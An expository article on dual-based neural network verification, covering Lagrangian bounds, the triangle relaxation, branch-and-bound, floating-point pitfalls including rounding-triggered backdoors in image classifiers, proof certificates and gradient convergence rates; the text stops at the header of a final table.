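# The Cost of Dual-Based Neural Network Verification: Gradient Methods, Strong Convexity and Branch-and-Bound

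## Proving a property of a neural network with a lower bound

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. The best-known case is robustness to small changes. An image classifier may change its answer when someone alters an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. An attack program's failure to find adversarial examples does not prove that none exist, since a stronger attack may succeed.

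*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) uses Lagrangian duality, a technique from optimisation theory for bounding an optimum that is too hard to compute. A dual-based verifier calculates a lower bound, a number that the network's output provably never falls below. If the property is written as a requirement that the output be positive, a positive lower bound proves it. Raising the bound above zero takes computation, and for some networks no amount of computation on a given dual is enough.

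### From a property to a minimum

A property is a claim that if a network's input lies in a set X, its output lies in a set Y. For robustness around an input x₀, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, take X to be all inputs within a distance ε of x₀ and Y to be all outputs in which the correct class has the highest score. The distance is often the largest change to any single coordinate, which makes X a box. For a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, the box has 3,072 dimensions, and ε is typically 2/255 or 8/255 of the full brightness range.

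Turning this into a minimisation takes one subtraction. Write s_c for the score of the correct class and s_j for the score of some wrong class j. The classifier keeps its answer on X exactly when s_c(x) − s_j(x) stays positive for every x in X and every j. The subtraction is linear, so it can go into the weights of the last layer, and the margin becomes the single output f of a slightly modified network. The verification problem is then

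min f(x) over x in X: is it positive?

With ten classes there are nine such questions per image. The same form covers more than robustness, because any combination of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities in the outputs can be encoded in a few extra layers. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) therefore reduces verification to finding the sign of a minimum. Control engineers also use this form to verify Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities whose steady decrease shows that a controlled system is stable. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) verifies this decrease by checking whether the energy now minus the energy one step later is positive throughout a box of states. Dvijotham and colleagues instead maximise the violation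 of the property, which flips the signs and turns lower bounds into upper bounds.

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A network with one input and two of them already causes trouble:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 1/4, for x in [−1, 1].

The two ReLU terms cancel, so f equals 1/4 everywhere and the property holds. But suppose the two ReLUs are separate neurons with outputs y₁ and y₂, as they would be in a large network where nobody has noticed the duplication. A method that approximates each neuron on its own loses the fact that y₁ and y₂ are always equal, so it cannot prove the property.

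### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so it has two linear phases. Fixing the phase of every ReLU makes the network a linear function on a region described by linear inequalities. Minimising it there is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. The difficulty is that k ReLUs can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of phases.

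*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses this observation to show that the search for a violating input is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A list of phases serves as the certificate, and a linear program checks it. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. The paper also repairs a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard. That proof relied on a small subnetwork meant to accept only inputs near 0 or 1, but the subnetwork also accepts everything in between. The corrected proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each, and needs only one hidden layer and one output.

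A shorter construction, which Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives in a remark, makes the hardness easy to see. Take a graph, give each vertex i an input xᵢ in [0, 1], and use two ReLUs per edge. In minimisation form, with a whole number t as threshold, the network is

f(x) = t − Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)] = t − Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the edges. Hold all inputs but one fixed. The sum is convex in the remaining input, so moving that input to the better of its endpoints, 0 or 1, never makes the sum smaller. Doing this for each input in turn leads to a minimum of f at which every vertex has the value 0 or 1. That is a division of the vertices into two groups, and the sum counts the edges between them. So f is positive everywhere exactly when no division cuts t or more edges. Deciding this is the Max-Cut problem,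 which is NP-hard, and a verifier that was always exact and always fast would solve it.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) largely rules out the possibility that verification is hard only for networks with many inputs. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions on which it is linear, and a verifier can check them one by one. The paper proves that this naive enumeration is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the standard assumption that 3-SAT requires exponential time, is true. The hard networks might still be contrived in another way, because the hardness might need weights that line up exactly.

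Soltanalian's main theorem addresses the second escape. It covers networks that an adversary chooses, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ then added to every weight and bias. Even with this noise, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every such network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. The proof uses networks built from formulas with m clauses, whose outputs clear or miss the threshold by m/60. This margin grows as fast as the combined effect of the noise, so the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

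These theorems cover the worst case, so they don't show how hard it is to verify a typical trained network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe six image classifiers trained with the aim of making their robustness provable. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, received 10,000 robustness questions about each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, with rates for individual networks ranging from 1.32% to 14.33%. Most questions about these networks are therefore tractable, but enough are not that Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a bottleneck for further progress in this kind of training.

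### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it also never answers "unknown" and reports a violation only when there is one. Liu and colleagues define the terms this way and treat termination as a separate requirement.

A lower bound on its own gives a sound but incomplete verifier. If b ≤ min f and b is positive, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the bound may be loose. The value f(x) at any x in X is an upper bound on the minimum, and an x with f(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample. Practical tools therefore begin with an attack, which searches for such an x. The usual pipeline of α,β-CROWN, as Li and colleagues describe it, runs this search by gradient descent, then computes a lower bound that is quick to compute, and starts an exhaustive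 search only if both are inconclusive.

A program that implements a sound algorithm can still have bugs, and one of the competition's benchmarks is designed to catch them. It encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The right answer for each is known before any verifier runs. The encoding uses the same kind of ReLU gadgets as the hardness proofs.

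### The triangle relaxation

To obtain a lower bound, a verifier replaces the exact behaviour of ReLUs with a looser approximation that is easier to minimise over. This requires numbers l and u, called the neuron's intermediate bounds, such that the ReLU's input z satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in X. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU always outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. In both cases it is linear on X and needs no approximation. Only ReLUs with l < 0 < u make the problem difficult. These are called unstable, though De Palma and colleagues call them ambiguous.

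The graph of an unstable ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). Its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, is the triangle with those three corners. Three inequalities describe the triangle:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle's upper edge lies on the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns verification over a box into a linear program. This program allows all the values the network can compute, plus some it cannot, so its minimum is at most the network's true minimum.

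The size of the triangle depends on the intermediate bounds. At z = 0 the true output is 0, while the triangle permits values up to −ul/(u − l), which is 1/2 for the range [−1, 1] and 1/4 for [−1/2, 1/2]. Good intermediate bounds therefore improve every later step, but they take computation to find. The input of a hidden neuron is the output of a smaller network, and the verifier has to bound it from below and above before it can write down that neuron's triangle. It does this layer by layer. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that a practical network may require solving millions of these subproblems. According to De Palma and colleagues, a common compromise is to use a fast method for the hidden neurons and save the slower one for the final output.

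In the two-neuron example both ReLUs receive x, so l = −1 and u = 1, and the upper line is (x + 1)/2. The relaxed problem is to minimise y₁ − y₂ + 1/4. The minimum makes y₁ as small as its triangle permits, which is max(0, x), and y₂ as large as possible, which is (x + 1)/2. What remains is a function of x alone:

max(0, x) − (x + 1)/2 + 1/4.

For negative x this equals −x/2 − 1/4, and for positive x it equals x/2 − 1/4. Both are smallest at x = 0, where the value is −1/4. The true minimum is 1/4, so the property is true, but the relaxation cannot prove it. At the relaxed solution y₁ is 0 and y₂ is 1/2, although both neurons have the same input.

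The Max-Cut network has the same problem. Each edge contributes two ReLUs with inputs xᵢ − xⱼ and xⱼ − xᵢ, both between −1 and 1, and their upper lines add up to 1 whatever the inputs are. The relaxed minimum is therefore t minus the number of edges, as if one division could cut every edge. For a triangle with t = 3, the relaxed minimum is 0, but the true minimum is 1 because no division cuts more than two edges.

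### Multipliers and the dual function

A general-purpose solver can handle the linear program directly, but it becomes slow for large networks. The dual approach moves the constraints into the objective. Let v stand for all the network variables, and write the constraints as cᵢ(v) ≤ 0. The Lagrangian charges a price λᵢ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, for violating each of them:

L(v, λ) = f(v) + Σ λᵢ cᵢ(v).

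Multipliers for equality constraints can have either sign. The dual function g(λ) is the minimum of L(v, λ) over v for fixed λ. This minimisation is called the inner problem. A few simple constraints, such as the box constraint on the inputs, usually stay in the inner problem and have no multipliers.

Every value of g is a lower bound on the minimum of f under the constraints, a fact known as weak duality. Each multiplier λᵢ is at least zero, and if v satisfies the constraints, each cᵢ(v) is at most zero, so L(v, λ) ≤ f(v). Since g(λ) is the minimum of L over all v, it is no larger than L(v, λ), and so g(λ) ≤ f(v) for every permitted v.

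Strong duality means that the best multipliers reach the minimum of the relaxed problem exactly. For the triangle relaxation this is ordinary linear programming duality, and Salman and colleagues prove it for a broad family of relaxations that treat one layer at a time. Strong duality applies only to the relaxed problem, so a perfect dual solver would still return −1/4 in the example. Dvijotham and colleagues instead take the dual of the original non-convex problem, and prove that for ReLU networks it is equivalent to the dual of the triangle relaxation.

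The example is small enough to carry this through. The constraints that matter are −y₁ ≤ 0, x − y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ − (x + 1)/2 ≤ 0. The lower bounds on y₂ play no part, since the objective pushes y₂ upwards. With multipliers p, a and r, the Lagrangian becomes

L = (1 − p − a) y₁ + (r − 1) y₂ + (a − r/2) x + 1/4 − r/2.

Nothing else restricts y₁ and y₂, so the inner minimum is minus infinity unless their coefficients vanish. That forces r = 1 and p = 1 − a, and because p cannot be negative, a lies in [0, 1]. The expression that is left is (a − 1/2)x − 1/4. Over x in [−1, 1], the smallest value of (a − 1/2)x is −|a − 1/2|, so

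g(a) = −1/4 − |a − 1/2|.

The best choice, a = 1/2, gives −1/4, the same bound as the linear program. The worst choices, a = 0 and a = 1, give −3/4.

The multiplier a is also the slope of a linear lower bound on the first neuron, because the line y = ax lies on or below the graph of the ReLU for any a in [0, 1]. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attaches a free slope of this kind to every unstable ReLU. Once the slopes are chosen, the verifier substitutes the linear bounds backwards from the output to the input and minimises the resulting linear function over the box. This procedure, called bound propagation, takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training and amounts to evaluating the dual function at a single point.

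### Improving the bound and stopping early

For each fixed v the Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers. The dual function is a minimum of such linear functions and is therefore concave, but it can have kinks, as g does at a = 1/2. At a kink there is no gradient, and a supergradient takes its place. A vector s is a supergradient of g at λ if

g(λ′) ≤ g(λ) + s · (λ′ − λ) for every λ′.

A supergradient of g at λ is the slope of a plane that touches g at λ and lies nowhere below it. Solving the inner problem gives one without extra computation. If v* solves the inner problem at λ, the constraint values cᵢ(v*) form a supergradient, because g(λ′) ≤ L(v*, λ′) and the right-hand side is linear in λ′. A supergradient step raises the multipliers of the constraints that v* violates and lowers the multipliers of those it strictly satisfies.

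In the example, the supergradient with respect to a is the minimising x. The ascent starts at a = 0, where the inner problem minimises −x/2 − 1/4. Its solution is x = 1, so the bound is −3/4 and the supergradient is 1. A step of length 1/4 leads to a = 1/4 and a bound of −1/2. A second step of the same length leads to a = 1/2 and a bound of −1/4, which is the maximum.

All three numbers are valid lower bounds on f, so a solver that stops after one step still gives a valid bound, though a weaker one than it could have reached. Dvijotham and colleagues call such a method "anytime", and De Palma and colleagues rely on the same property to interrupt their solvers at any point. A method that minimises over x, y₁ and y₂ directly has no such guarantee. If it stops early, its value is above the relaxed minimum and may also be above the true minimum. The dual guarantee requires the verifier to solve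 the inner problem exactly, or at least bound it from below. An approximate inner solution gives a value slightly above g(λ), and weak duality does not guarantee that this value is a lower bound on f.

### Branch-and-bound

No choice of a proves the example, since g never rises above −1/4. Branch-and-bound can get a tighter bound by dividing the problem. When the bound is negative and no counterexample has been found, the verifier splits the problem in two, for instance into one subproblem where the input of some unstable ReLU is at least zero and one where it is negative. That ReLU is linear in each subproblem, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The smaller of the two bounds is valid for the whole problem. The verifier discards any subproblem with a positive bound, splits the rest again, and stops when none are left or when it finds an input with f(x) ≤ 0. Splitting the input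 range at x = 0 is enough to prove the example. The linear program is exact once every unstable ReLU has a fixed sign, so the search ends, but k unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ subproblems. Xu and colleagues add that the bounding method must be able to detect combinations of signs that no input produces, which some earlier work had taken for granted. Otherwise, the search may be incomplete even after every split.

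The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much branch-and-bound adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs an attack and then bound propagation with and without optimised slopes, but never splits. Ladner and colleagues credit it with 544 proved properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. Splitting does not account for the whole difference, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and has results in 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN.

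## Three sources of error in a computed bound

The running example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 1/4 has a true minimum of 1/4, but its dual function at a = 0 gives a bound of only −3/4. This error of 1 is the sum of two gaps. The relaxation gap is the true minimum minus the best bound the relaxation allows. The triangle relaxation allows at best −1/4, so this gap is 1/2. The optimisation gap is that best bound minus the bound at the multipliers the solver found. It is also 1/2, because the dual was evaluated at a = 0 instead of a = 1/2.

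A computer adds rounding error, because it stores numbers with limited precision. Write d* for the largest value of the dual function g, λ for the multipliers found, and b for the number the computer returns. Then

min f − b = (min f − d*) + (d* − g(λ)) + (g(λ) − b),

where the brackets contain the relaxation gap, the optimisation gap and the rounding error. The two gaps are never negative, so they can only make the bound too low. That may cost the verifier a proof, but it never produces a false one. The rounding error can have either sign, and a negative one can lift b above the true minimum.

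More gradient steps shrink only the optimisation gap. The relaxed constraints allow the point where y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1/2, which has the value −1/4, so by weak duality no multipliers can give a higher bound. A verifier has to change the constraints to exclude this point, for instance by splitting the problem.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Taking the dual of the original non-convex problem does not remove the relaxation gap either, because for ReLU networks this dual is equivalent to the dual of the triangle relaxation. Dvijotham and colleagues showed this equivalence, and Salman and colleagues extended it well beyond ReLU networks.

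Salman and colleagues prove strong duality for the relaxed problem assuming only that the functions bounding each activation from below and above have limited slopes between the neuron's intermediate bounds. The usual textbook proof requires Slater's condition, that some point satisfies every inequality strictly, which verification problems can easily violate. Suppose a neuron's input z is always −1, but a loose method has given it the bounds −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation narrows to a corner at z = −1, so its inequalities can't all hold strictly there. Splits can have the same effect. If x lies in [−1, 1] and a second neuron receives ReLU(x) − 1, then requiring this second input to be non-negative forces ReLU(x) to equal 1, again a corner. Their proof avoids Slater's condition by showing that a small loosening of the constraints lowers the relaxed minimum by at most a fixed multiple of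 that loosening. Strong duality therefore also holds in the subproblems of branch-and-bound.

The two duals are equivalent under a different condition, which is that no two outputs of a nonlinear layer depend on the same input. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers meet this condition, and so does max pooling over windows that do not overlap. For a ReLU layer, for example, once the multipliers are fixed, the inner problem separates into one minimisation per neuron, of μz − λ·ReLU(z) over l ≤ z ≤ u. This expression is linear in (z, ReLU(z)), and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. The hull here is the triangle, so both duals give the same value.

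The relaxed problem and both duals thus share one optimum, d*, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. The gap appears because each neuron gets its own convex hull, not because of convexity alone. In the example, the convex hull of all triples (x, y₁, y₂) that the network can produce lies in the plane y₁ = y₂, where f equals 1/4, so minimising over this hull would prove the property. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) explains that relaxations that treat several neurons jointly can pass the barrier.

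### What an exact solution gains

The theorems do not show how far practical verifiers are from the barrier. If most of their looseness were optimisation gap, better solvers would be enough. To find out, Salman and colleagues compared three methods:

- The greedy method sets all multipliers by a fixed rule in a backward pass, both for the intermediate bounds and for the final output.
- The intermediate method keeps the greedy intermediate bounds but solves the final linear program exactly.
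- The exact method also solves linear programs for every intermediate bound, and so reaches the barrier.

Salman and colleagues estimate that the exact method requires solving about 100,000 linear programs for a network with 10,000 neurons and ten images, which would take around 11 days at ten seconds each. Their experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and used more than 22 CPU-years.

The table gives results for small networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, which classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each entry is the percentage of test images that a method certifies as correctly classified under every change of at most ε per pixel. MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes ReLU phases as binary variables, had an hour per problem. The last column gives an upper limit on the percentage, which excludes all images with a known error or counterexample.

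| Training | ε | Greedy | Exact linear programs | MIPVerify | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 24.15 | 34.30 | 51.33 | 79.57 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.66 | 38.41 | 65.63 | 83.75 |
| On the greedy dual bound | 0.1 | 81.68 | 82.76 | 85.55 | 85.55 |
| On the greedy dual bound | 0.3 | 33.15 | 39.83 | 40.15 | 40.15 |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, exact linear programming certifies about 10 percentage points more than the greedy method. MIPVerify certifies another 27 points, and no solver could gain any of those from the triangle relaxation alone. The relaxation gap is therefore the larger obstacle for this network, as it is for the normally trained one.

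Networks trained on the greedy dual bound learn weights that make the bound tight, so at ε = 0.1 the greedy method is only about 4 points from the true value. At ε = 0.3 the difference is 7 points, and solving the linear programs exactly recovers 6.68 of them, so nearly all the loss came from the optimisation gap. The network at ε = 0.3 is not very useful, however, because it misclassifies 39% of unaltered images.

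A second experiment measured the largest ε that each method could certify, on ten images per network. For a small convolutional MNIST network with normal training, the average was 0.0150 for the greedy method, 0.0163 with an exact final linear program, and 0.0189 with exact intermediate bounds as well. About two thirds of the improvement came from the intermediate bounds. An attack needed an average ε of 0.0527 to find counterexamples. Over all the MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the attack's ε was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. These ratios may overstate the relaxation gap, because a stronger attack might succeed at a smaller ε. The comparison with MIPVerify avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion for networks not trained for certification.

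### Stopping on the sign

A verifier needs only the sign of the minimum, so it rarely has to find d* accurately. In exact arithmetic, multipliers λ prove the property when g(λ) > 0, which means that the optimisation gap is smaller than d*. Since d* is the property's margin, min f, minus the relaxation gap, the proof succeeds when the two gaps add up to less than the margin.

Replacing the constant 1/4 in the example with a number c shows how much this matters. The true minimum is then c, and the dual function is

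g(a) = c − 1/2 − |a − 1/2|.

For c = 2, the starting point a = 0 gives a bound of 1, so the solver needs no steps. For c = 1, the starting point gives a bound of 0, which is not enough, but one step of length 1/4 raises it to 1/4. The solver can stop there, although the best bound is 1/2. For c = 0.51, the solver has to find a to within 0.01 of 1/2. For c between 0 and 1/2, the property is true, but no choice of a proves it. On the same network, the solver can therefore need no steps, many steps or a split, depending on the margin. How fast the optimisation gap shrinks depends on the curvature of the dual function.

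Stopping early saves the most in branch-and-bound, where a verifier may compute thousands of bounds. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) makes it a formal rule: the verifier closes a subproblem once a dual certificate shows that the safety margin is non-negative everywhere in the relaxation. (This rule counts a margin of zero as safe.)

A solver can also stop when no choice of multipliers can give a positive bound. Any point that satisfies the relaxed constraints and has a value of zero or less shows that d* ≤ 0, so the verifier should split instead of improving the multipliers. Dual ascent does not usually find such a point, because the solutions to its inner problems tend to violate the constraints that have multipliers.

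A solver that stops at the first positive bound may return a very small one. If the bound is 10⁻⁸, a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ can change its sign.

### How rounding can produce a false proof

Computers approximate real numbers with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. As a result, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. This order varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

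Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to refute robustness claims by MIPVerify. Their attack leaves the network unchanged and has three steps:

1. It darkens a natural image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. A change of less than 10⁻⁷ in the brightness factor would then reverse the verdict.
2. It uses MIPVerify to find the permitted alteration of this image that comes closest to changing the classification.
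3. It adds random perturbations of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of the altered image and keeps those that reduce the margin, until the network misclassifies the result.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images and five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. They found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. The attack worked best against a fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors, succeeding on 25 of 32 colour images from CIFAR-10. The attacker needs an image very close to the limit of what the network handles correctly, so the success rate doesn't estimate how often MIPVerify is wrong about ordinary images.

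CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. The decomposition of the error explains this result, because rounding can make the bound for a false property positive only if it raises the bound by more than the relaxation gap and the optimisation gap combined. Loose bounds therefore leave a margin for rounding error that a complete verifier lacks.

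An attacker who designs the network can remove this cushion. Jia and Rinard built a small network in which every ReLU is stable over the input set, so the relaxation is exact. The score of one class is the output of a ReLU whose input never exceeds zero in exact arithmetic, and the score of the other class is fixed at 10⁻⁷. The second class therefore always wins in exact arithmetic, and CROWN certifies this. But rounding can push the ReLU's input above 10⁻⁷, and they found inputs that changed the classification in all five implementations.

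Jia and Rinard point out that a small safety margin does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, whether it means accepting only bounds above 10⁻⁵ or verifying for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999. A network's designer can multiply its scores by 10⁷, which also multiplies the rounding errors, and can hide the factor by spreading it over several layers.

### Exact networks and deployed networks

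Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors may certify the wrong version of the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs on a particular machine.

Careful verifiers use directed rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up after every operation so that the interval always contains the exact value. Szász and colleagues prove that this interval may still not contain the value the deployed network computes. For example, a neuron might add 512 ones, then add and subtract 2²⁴. In this order the result is exactly 512, and interval arithmetic returns 512 as both bounds. If a machine instead starts with 2²⁴ and subtracts it last, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Interval arithmetic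 covers all possible results if it follows the order that gives the most extreme value, but Szász and colleagues suspect that finding this order is NP-hard. They show that sorting the terms by size does not always find it.

They used such neurons as triggers for backdoors in an MNIST classifier. When a trigger fires, accuracy drops from 98.11% to 0.11%. With one trigger, the classifier failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time but worked normally with batches of ten. Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, which is part of α,β-CROWN. All ten detected this backdoor. None reliably detected a backdoor that reacts to numerical precision or the backdoor based on 512 ones. The 512-ones backdoor never fired in the eight environments they tried, although floating-point arithmetic permits it to fire.

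These backdoors need weights that an attacker has chosen, so they do not show that rounding often invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. They matter most when someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source. Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier, but they expect that such a verifier would have to assume a deterministic environment and reproduce its precision, rounding and order of operations.

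### Rechecking stored multipliers

Errors inside the verifier are easier to handle because weak duality holds for all permitted multipliers, however the solver found them. If rounding during the ascent leads to a = 0.4999 instead of 1/2, the bound is −0.2501 instead of −0.25, which is slightly weaker but still valid. The solver can therefore use fast, imprecise arithmetic and store its final multipliers as a certificate. Only the last evaluation of the bound needs careful arithmetic, and a separate program can do it with directed rounding or exact fractions.

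The check is short. Write the relaxed constraints as Av ≤ b, where b is now a vector of constants, and suppose the claim is that q·v ≤ β for every v that satisfies them. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* lists three conditions for the checker to test:

λ ≥ 0,  λᵀA = qᵀ,  λᵀb ≤ β.

Together they prove the claim, because q·v = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb ≤ β. In the example, a lower bound of −1/4 on f amounts to the claim that y₂ − y₁ ≤ 1/2. The certificate assigns the multipliers 1/2, 1/2 and 1 to the constraints −y₁ ≤ 0, x − y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ − x/2 ≤ 1/2. Their weighted sum is

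−y₁/2 + (x − y₁)/2 + y₂ − x/2 = y₂ − y₁ ≤ 1/2,

which is the claim.

Rounded multipliers may slightly violate the equality λᵀA = qᵀ. If this leaves y₁ with a nonzero coefficient δ, and nothing else restricts y₁, the inner minimum is minus infinity. The checker can repair this by using the known range 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 1. The term δy₁ is then at least −|δ|, so the bound drops by at most |δ|.

A complete proof also needs certificates for the intermediate bounds, because the triangles are valid only if those bounds are, and for every subproblem that branch-and-bound closes. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added such proofs to Marabou, a complete verifier based on linear programming and splitting. Their checker confirms that each split in the tree covers both phases of a ReLU, and tests the multipliers stored at each leaf. To save space, Marabou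 keeps one vector of multipliers for each current lower or upper bound and updates it when the bound improves. The tree can still be very large. A counterexample is a short proof that a property fails, but if every property that holds also had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Isac and colleagues tested proof production on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where Marabou proved 113 properties. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the problems. The researchers had switched off some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods because they could not yet produce proofs for them, so the overhead for the full verifier may differ. Of more than 1.46 million leaves, 77 failed the check because of rounding errors. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic confirmed Marabou's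 answer for all 77, in under 20 seconds each.

This checker also uses floating-point arithmetic (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*) wrote a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and formally proved the correctness of its core, the step that turns multipliers into a contradiction. On 90 problems from robot navigation, the original checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the new one about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to data structures they chose for ease of proof, rather than to exact arithmetic. They leave a correctness proof for the whole checker to future work.

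The alternative is to prove the verifier itself correct, which Desmartin and colleagues consider close to infeasible for a mature tool. Single components can be proved correct, however. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal model of the partitioning algorithm in the VERAPAK verifier and proves that it is correct and always terminates.

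An exact check of a certificate still applies only to the network in exact arithmetic. Restricting the numbers the network uses can extend the check to the deployed network. Jia and Rinard suggest making all activations multiples of some s₀ and all weights multiples of some s₁, with s₀s₁ larger than twice the worst possible implementation error. Every exact result is then a multiple of s₀s₁, so rounding the computed value to the nearest such multiple recovers the exact result, whatever the order of the additions. However, researchers know much less about training and verifying robust networks of this kind than about ordinary ones.

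## How curvature determines the number of gradient steps

Each step of dual ascent takes about the same computation whatever the values of the multipliers, so the computation needed to close the optimisation gap is roughly proportional to the number of steps. That number depends on the curvature of the dual function g. Textbooks state the relevant results for minimising a convex function F, and they apply to the dual with F = −g. The optimisation gap d* − g(λ) is then F(λ) − F*, where F* is the minimum of F, and the negative of a supergradient of g is a subgradient of F.

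### Smooth, strongly convex and sharp functions

The number of steps depends on four constants. Write ‖·‖ for ordinary distance.

- F is Lipschitz with constant G if |F(λ) − F(λ′)| ≤ G‖λ − λ′‖, so no slope is steeper than G.
- F is smooth with constant L if ‖∇F(λ) − ∇F(λ′)‖ ≤ L‖λ − λ′‖, which rules out kinks. (This L is a number, not the Lagrangian L(v, λ).)
- F is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if F(λ′) ≥ F(λ) + s·(λ′ − λ) + (μ/2)‖λ′ − λ‖² for every subgradient s at λ.
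- F is sharp with constant α > 0 if F(λ) − F* ≥ αD, where D is the distance from λ to the nearest minimiser.

*Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, 2014) illustrates smoothness and strong convexity with parabolas that touch F at any chosen point. If F is smooth, a parabola of curvature L can touch it there and stay on or above it everywhere, and if F is strongly convex, one of curvature μ can touch it there and stay on or below it.

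The function λ²/2 is both smooth and strongly convex. |λ| is neither, because it has a kink at zero and is straight everywhere else, but it is sharp. Their sum is strongly convex but still has a kink. A function cannot be both smooth and sharp when the multipliers can move freely around the minimum. At distance D from the minimum, a smooth function has risen by at most LD²/2 and a sharp one by at least αD, but αD is larger than LD²/2 when D is small.

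### Steps needed for a given error

The slowest of the standard rates follows from one inequality. Let λ* be a minimiser, s a subgradient at λ, and λ⁺ = λ − ηs the result of a step of size η. Expanding the square and using convexity gives

‖λ⁺ − λ*‖² ≤ ‖λ − λ*‖² − 2η(F(λ) − F*) + η²‖s‖².

If the ascent starts at distance R from λ* and no slope exceeds G, adding up this inequality over t steps shows that the average error is at most R²/(2ηt) + ηG²/2. The best fixed step, η = R/(G√t), reduces this limit to GR/√t, so reaching an error of ε takes at most (GR/ε)² steps. A verifier can keep the best bound it has found, which is at least as good as the average. The analysis also holds when multipliers must be nonnegative, because resetting a negative one to zero only moves it closer to λ*.

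Smoothness helps because the gradient shrinks as the iterates approach the minimum, so a fixed step size produces shorter moves. A step of size 1/L lowers F by at least ‖∇F‖²/(2L). Accelerated methods converge faster by computing the gradient at a point extrapolated from the last two iterates. *LongTails* (2026), a collection of automated research in optimisation, includes a version of the accelerated rate formalised in the proof checker Lean, and the proof does not depend on the number of variables.

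The table lists error bounds that Bubeck proves, with κ = L/μ. The step counts use G = R = L = 1 and μ = 0.1.

| Shape of F | Order of steps | Error after t steps | Steps for ε = 0.01 | Steps for ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
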